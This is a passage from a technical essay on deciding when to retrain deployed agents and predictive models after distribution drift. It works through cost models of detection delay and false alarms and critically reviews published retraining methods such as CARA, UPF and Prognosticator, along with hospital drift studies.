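Now suppose that performance is stable except for one sudden change per 1,000 episodes, after which the agent loses 1 per episode until it is retrained. R is still 50, retraining takes no time and it fully repairs the policy. Every false alarm also leads to retraining. The costs per 1,000 episodes are:

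| Rule | Loss before the alarm | Necessary retraining | Needless retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait: delay 74, one false alarm per 10,000 episodes | 74 | 50 | 5 | 129 |
| Early alarm: delay 18, one false alarm per 1,000 | 18 | 50 | 50 | 118 |
| Early alarm: delay 18, one false alarm per 500 | 18 | 50 | 100 | 168 |

The early alarm saves 56 per change, and each needless retraining costs 50. It therefore costs less overall than the waiting rule if it causes fewer than 1.12 extra needless retrainings per change. The two rules break even when the early monitor raises about one false alarm per 820 episodes. If each failure cost ten times as much, the break-even point would rise to about eleven extra needless retrainings per change. If retraining cost ten times as much, it would fall to one for every nine changes.

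The delays of 74 and 18 episodes come from the delay formula for shifts of 0.5 and 1 standard deviations, with one chance false alarm per 10,000 readings. If chance were the only source of false alarms, the early rule's total would be just 73. The rates in the table are higher because they include alarms triggered by harmless changes, which a stricter limit doesn't remove. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls these changes "virtual drift": the agent's observations change, but the best action in a given situation does not. In "real drift" the best action changes, as when a robot is penalized for touching an object it used to be rewarded for touching.

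The same reasoning applies to a single alarm. Retraining at once saves 56 if the change is real and wastes 50 if it isn't, so it pays when the probability of a real change is above 50/106, or 47%. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes the simpler rule of retraining when that probability exceeds the cost of needless retraining divided by the cost of not adapting. With these numbers, the threshold would be 50/56, or 89%, which is too strict here because the rule ignores that a real change will require retraining anyway. The paper also recommends assuming a higher probability of change around known events, such as a product launch. For a robot arm, that could mean the week after a firmware update.

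A cheap check before retraining can do better than either rule. Suppose the early monitor raises one false alarm per 500 episodes, and after each alarm the operator runs a check that costs 5 units, takes ten episodes and is always correct. The loss before retraining is then 28, one retraining costs 50 and three checks cost 15, for a total of 93. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) makes a similar point by adding two alternatives to retraining or doing nothing. The operator can also alert a person or return to an earlier model, each with its own cost.

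### Retraining before enough new data exists

The calculation so far assumes that retraining always works, but a policy retrained 18 episodes after a change has seen only 18 episodes of the new conditions. Suppose that a policy trained on n such episodes still loses 5/n per episode until the next change. That is 0.28 per episode after training on 18 episodes and 0.07 after training on 74. Over the rest of the 1,000 episodes, this adds 273 to the total for the early rule and 63 to the total for waiting, bringing them to 391 and 192.

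With these numbers, the best time to retrain is about 71 episodes after the change, even if the operator knows exactly when the change happened.

An early alarm is still useful if the operator takes another measure before retraining. Suppose a slower fallback policy takes over at the alarm and loses 0.3 per episode while the robot collects data until episode 74. If the operator can also use those data to identify false alarms, each false alarm adds 17 to the loss instead of 50. With one false alarm per 1,000 episodes, the total loss is about 165, which is less than the loss from waiting.

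### Weighing staleness against the cost of retraining

Most research on when to retrain concerns models that make predictions, not agents that act. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) proposes an algorithm, CARA, that compares the cost of retraining with staleness, the cost of keeping an old model.

CARA's measure of staleness depends on what users are asking. In the paper's example, an estate agency's customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio apartments change, a drift detector raises an alarm, but retraining would hardly improve the customers' answers. For each query, CARA therefore weights the model's errors on recent labelled data by how closely the data resemble the query. It then subtracts the same quantity computed on the training data, so a task that was always difficult doesn't count as staleness.

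CARA has three variants. One retrains when current staleness passes a threshold, another when accumulated staleness does, and the third at a fixed interval. All three tune their settings on past data to minimize total cost. In the steady-decline model, the accumulated loss at the best interval, gT²/2, equals R, which suggests R as the threshold for the second variant.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared CARA with an "oracle" that knows all the data in advance and finds the cheapest possible schedule. The table shows how far each method's cost was above the oracle's, averaged over a range of retraining costs, with the average number of retrainings in brackets:

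| Dataset | CARA, threshold | Retrain when staleness exceeds the retraining cost | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 8% (2.4) | 11% (1.5) | 286% (20.0) | 157% (11.6) |
| Flight delays | 6% (27.7) | 9% (23.1) | 86% (24.0) | 100% (10.6) |
| Forest cover | 26% (16.6) | 26% (15.7) | 74% (43.2) | 57% (26.0) |

The second column shows a simple rule with nothing to tune, which did nearly as well as CARA. The two drift detectors did much worse, partly because they ignore the cost of retraining. But the comparison favours CARA, because "cost" here includes CARA's own estimate of staleness instead of the mistakes the models actually made. Averaged over retraining costs, ADWIN was more accurate than every variant of CARA on all three datasets. On forest cover, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 70% for the best CARA variant. The abstract's claim that CARA achieves better accuracy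 with fewer retrainings therefore doesn't hold for these averages, though it may hold when the retraining cost is low.

### Forecasting whether retraining will pay

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, went a step further and forecast the performance of models that don't exist yet. Their paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, reduces all costs to one ratio:

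α = c / (eN)

Here c is the cost of retraining, e the cost of one mistake and N the number of predictions per period. If a model makes 10,000 predictions a month, each mistake costs $2 and retraining costs $2,000, then α = 0.1. Retraining pays if it lowers the monthly error rates by a total of more than 10 percentage points, for example by 3 points in each of the next four months. The total cost over all periods is

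eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates)

Regol and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the number of retrainings worth considering, T − √(α/L). T is the number of periods, and L is the largest change in error rate that can come from training on the next dataset instead of the current one. With eight periods, α = 0.5 and L = 0.01, the limit is 0.93, which is less than one, so the operator shouldn't retrain at all. The limit never excludes a worthwhile retraining, but it can allow too many. On one synthetic dataset it ruled out retraining only when α was above 0.96, while the best possible schedule included no retraining once α reached about 0.5.

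Below that limit, their method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), decides in five steps:

1. Train models on past datasets and measure their error rates on later data.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the error rate from the date of training, the date of use, the gap between them and the latest shift in the average inputs.
3. Turn each prediction into a Beta distribution, which describes an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1.
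4. Add up the cost of all remaining periods, once for retraining now and once for keeping the current model. Both sums include the later retrainings that the same rule would choose.
5. Compare the two totals at their 95% quantile, the value that each has only a 5% chance of exceeding, and choose the option with the lower one.

After every period, the method adds the new results and refits the regression. The regression is simple because the experiments began with only 21 measured error rates.

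The quantile rule makes decisions more cautious. Suppose that keeping the model has an expected cost of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and retraining has an expected cost of 2.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Keeping the model has the lower mean cost, but if both costs are normally distributed, the 95% quantiles are 2.66 for keeping and 2.26 for retraining, so the rule favors retraining.

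As published, though, the method uses the same variance for every forecast, treats forecasts as independent, and compares totals over the same number of periods. The two totals should therefore have nearly the same spread, so ranking them by quantile should give much the same result as ranking them by average. Yet Regol and colleagues found that the 95% quantile gave lower costs than the median on five of six datasets. On flight delays the cost fell from 2.37 to 2.27, and the published description doesn't explain a difference of that size.

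They tested UPF on seven datasets, two of them synthetic, over eight periods each. The models were ordinary classifiers, except on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, where each retraining included a search through 188 pretrained vision models. The rivals were three drift detectors (ADWIN, KSWIN and FHDDM), each at two sensitivity settings, and the three variants of CARA. The figures below combine the costs at ten values of α, and lower is better:

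| Dataset | Best drift detector | Best CARA variant | UPF | Best possible schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.810 | 2.715 | 2.578 | 2.422 |
| Flight delays | 2.635 | 2.275 | 2.287 | 2.230 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.1298 | 0.1294 | 0.1293 | 0.1275 |
| Game critiques | 0.3217 | 0.3202 | 0.3189 | 0.3170 |
| iWildCam | 3.737 | 3.753 | 3.050 | 2.497 |
| Gauss, synthetic | 0.3893 | 0.3841 | 0.3829 | 0.3724 |
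| Circles, synthetic | 0.0753 | 0.0726 | 0.0668 | 0.0627 |

UPF was best on six datasets and CARA was best on flight delays, so the abstract's claim that UPF consistently outperforms the other methods on all seven is slightly too strong. On three of those six, UPF beat CARA by less than 0.5%. The largest gain, 18% on iWildCam, is based on only three trials. On game critiques, when the retraining cost was low, UPF did worse than the other methods because it retrained about the right number of times but at the wrong moments.

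The detailed results for electricity prices show how the methods respond to the cost ratio:

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Cost, α = 0.1 | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Cost, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, 5% setting | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA, threshold | 0.33 | 2.73 | 0.0 | 2.78 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best possible schedule | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN can't account for the cost of retraining, so it retrained equally often in both cases. UPF adjusted how often it retrained, but when retraining was cheap it still did so less than half as often as the best schedule.

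The figures on the right-hand side of the table are inconsistent. At α = 0.9, neither CARA nor the best schedule ever retrained, so on the same data their costs should be the same, but the table gives 2.78 for CARA and 2.68 for the schedule. Ten trials also can't produce an average of 0.33 retrainings. The figures for the competing methods therefore seem to come from a different set of trials. That alone could explain the difference of 0.09 between UPF and CARA at α = 0.9.

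Operators rarely know α exactly. Regol and colleagues gave UPF and CARA wrong values of α on the game critiques, and the cost rose by more than 1% only when the value was far off. This agrees with the steady-decline model, in which the cost changes little near the best retraining interval.

### Schedules compared with error triggers

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared three rules for when to retrain a model in 3,933 simulated runs: a fixed schedule, a threshold on the recent error rate, and the ADWIN drift detector applied to the stream of errors. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and a new model took effect only after a delay. The data were synthetic streams and records of network attacks and loan defaults.

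When the model also made a small update after every example, none of 54 comparisons between retraining rules showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. This result applies to a simple linear model that is given the correct answer immediately after each prediction, and few robots get such immediate feedback.

When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, the choice of retraining rule changed accuracy after the drift by 15 to 55 percentage points. Retraining on a schedule did best under sudden and gradual drift, beating the error-based rules on synthetic data by 8.6 points and 9.8 to 16 points, respectively. The error-based rules did better only when old conditions kept returning.

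The error threshold often triggered all its retrainings before any drift had happened, which is unsurprising given how close it was to the normal error rate. The normal rate was 23.8% and the threshold was 27%, measured over a window of 200 examples. Chance alone gives the error rate in such a window a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the threshold was only about one standard deviation above normal, and roughly one window in seven would cross it without any drift. A properly calibrated threshold might have come much closer to the schedule's results.

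Schedules may have a further advantage after a sudden change. Dasari's simulator trains each new model on a buffer of recent data, so a model retrained right after the change learns mostly from old examples. A schedule retrains again later, when the buffer contains more examples from after the change. Schedules can also fail. When retraining was scheduled every 500 steps with a total delay of 520, each retraining was still running when the next was due, so the schedule skipped every second one.

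In a dataset of 590,000 card transactions that Dasari rejected, 190 of 428 input variables shifted significantly between the first half and the second, but the fraud model didn't consistently get worse. An alarm triggered by input shifts would have led to retraining for no clear benefit.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a rule for loan models that combines drift and reliability. When these pass set thresholds, the rule retrains the model, recalibrates its predicted probabilities, or does both. The paper assigns each retraining a cost of 5 units, so retraining in all nine periods costs 45.

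### Forecasts and pauses in reinforcement learning

Forecasting is harder for an agent, because a new policy takes different actions and so produces different data. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, found a way to forecast a policy's reward without modelling the environment. Their algorithm, Prognosticator, works as follows:

1. For each past episode, estimate the reward that a candidate policy would have earned. The estimate reweights the actual rewards by how much more or less likely the candidate was to take the recorded actions.
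2. Fit a curve to these estimates over time.
3. Extend the curve over the episodes until the next update.
4. Adjust the policy to raise the average forecast, and repeat.

Training on forecast performance can favour a policy that would have done worse in every past episode. Suppose policy A would have earned 10 in each of the last three episodes, and policy B would have earned 5, 7 and 9. A straight line through each series predicts 10 for A and 11 for B in the next episode, so the algorithm moves towards B, whereas training only on past performance would favour A.

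Chandak and colleagues tested the forecasting method Prognosticator on a simulated diabetes treatment, a recommender system and a task with a moving target, with conditions that changed at various speeds. They compared it with one method that learns only from the latest data and another that weights all past data equally. When nothing changed, Prognosticator had little or no advantage. As conditions changed faster, the other two methods quickly got worse while Prognosticator held up better. In the diabetes task, only the version of Prognosticator that reduces the variance of the estimates had a clear advantage. The results show the best of 2,000 settings for each method, and an operator couldn't try that many on a working robot.

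The method assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the agent's own actions don't cause the change. A torn gripper pad violates the first assumption, and ordinary pad wear violates the second because gripping causes it. Tyre wear, a motivating example in the paper, also depends on how the car is driven. The estimates in the first step need a policy that varies its actions, so they don't work for a deterministic one.

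In *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agent forecasts the next environment, trains in a model of it for a set time and then acts. *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2024) addresses how long to train. Its agent forecasts the future value of its actions, updates its policy for a while, then holds the policy fixed until the next forecast.

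Lee and colleagues derived an upper bound on regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy at each moment. If the environment never changes, the bound is lowest when the agent updates without pausing. If the environment does change, some pause lowers the part of the bound that comes from the change. In their example of a six-step interval, that part is 3 without a pause, and 1 with either four steps of updating and two of pause or two of updating and four of pause. The improvement therefore comes from dividing the interval in two, whichever part is longer. Reducing the upper bound doesn't guarantee lower regret.

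The experiments are more direct evidence but less clear-cut. In a small grid world, the goal moved at step 10,000. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, never found the best route again, while the version with forecasts found it shortly after step 15,000. A forecast can't predict a single unannounced move, so the method must have helped the agent recover from the change rather than prepare for it. In two simulated movement tasks with changing rewards, the agent with forecasts and pauses usually earned more reward than one with neither, and constant updating wasn't always best. The results varied considerably across 36 settings.

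By contrast, *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that the best deployed agents never stop adapting. The argument applies when an agent still receives a measure of its success after deployment and can't learn everything in advance. Under those conditions, there would be no reason to wait if updates required no resources and carried no risk. The two views are closer than they seem, since an agent that pauses between updates is still learning over the long run.

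### Evidence from hospitals

Some evidence from outside simulated environments comes from hospitals, though it concerns predictive models rather than agents. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Because the outcome can take up to two weeks to be known, retraining only after measured performance falls would always be late.

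They trained the model on data up to 2018 and then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020. Every day, a monitor compared the model's outputs over the latest 14 days with its outputs on earlier data, without using the patients' outcomes. They tried updating the model at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. They also tried updating it when the monitor detected a shift, using either recent data or all the data so far. They report that updating after a detected shift significantly improved the model's performance during the COVID-19 pandemic.

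The study supports acting before outcomes are known, but it covers a single pandemic and replays old records rather than testing a model in live use. Subasri and colleagues also tuned the alarm threshold, the amount of recent data used and several other settings. At the usual 5% significance level, daily tests over those 18 months would raise false alarms on about 27 days. However, the monitor raised no alarm over one harmless change, two hospitals' switch to a more sensitive heart test.

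Another medical study, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, found that performance was a poor guide to whether the data had drifted, and that drift detection depended heavily on the number of images. These findings are a further reason to monitor both performance and data drift. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* similarly recommends combining preventive, preemptive, responsive and reactive maintenance because each has different limitations.

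Retraining an agent immediately changes what it observes, because the new policy acts differently. If the operator retrains after a false alarm without recording a new baseline, this change can look like drift and trigger more false alarms. Predictors avoid this problem. A mortality forecast, for example, has at most an indirect effect on which patients arrive next week.

### Irreversible harm and needless updates

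The strongest reason to act early is to prevent irreversible harm. Suppose that after a change, one episode in 200 destroys an expensive part. If the alarm comes 18 episodes after the change, the chance of having lost at least one part by then is about 9%, and if it comes after 74 episodes, the chance is about 31%. Early action also saves time if retraining takes weeks. But the operator can prevent the damage by stopping the arm, which is quicker than retraining and doesn't require new data. The risk of such harm is therefore a clearer reason for a sensitive alarm than for early retraining.

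The case for waiting is that retraining can erase what an agent has already learned. *Enactive Drift Regulation and the Emergence Machine* (2026) argues, without test results, that retraining often causes forgetting. To include this risk in the cost model, suppose that one retraining in ten erases a skill and that each loss costs 200 before anyone notices. The effective cost of retraining then rises from 50 to 70. In the sudden-change example without a data shortage, waiting now costs 151 and the early alarm with one false alarm per 1,000 episodes costs 158, so waiting becomes the better rule.

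An update can also fit noise. Ten slips in a row may come from one bad batch of parts, and a policy retrained on those slips may grip all later parts too hard. Collecting more data reduces this risk, as does testing the new policy on old conditions before it replaces the current one.

### A comparison nobody seems to have made

No published study seems to compare retraining triggered by an information measure with retraining triggered by reward in the same agents. Both of Dasari's triggers use errors, and the models are classifiers. The papers on the Information Digital Twin measure only detection.

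In the HalfCheetah experiment, the information monitor's median detection delay was about seven episodes shorter than that of monitoring reward. If the cost model assigns a loss of 1 to each episode after the change and 50 to each retraining, the earlier detection saves 7 per change. About one extra needless retraining every seven changes would cancel that saving. Without a measured false-alarm rate, it's unclear whether the monitor would stay within that limit.

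A direct test would expose copies of the same agents to the same slowly growing faults, harmless changes, and periods without change. One group would retrain after an information alarm and another after a reward alarm, with both alarm thresholds set to produce the same false-alarm rate in normal operation. Both groups would use the same training method and wait for the same amount of new data, and they would be compared on total loss, including the loss from every retraining. The test should also include a third group that retrains on a fixed schedule, since in Dasari's experiments the schedule often performed better than both triggers.
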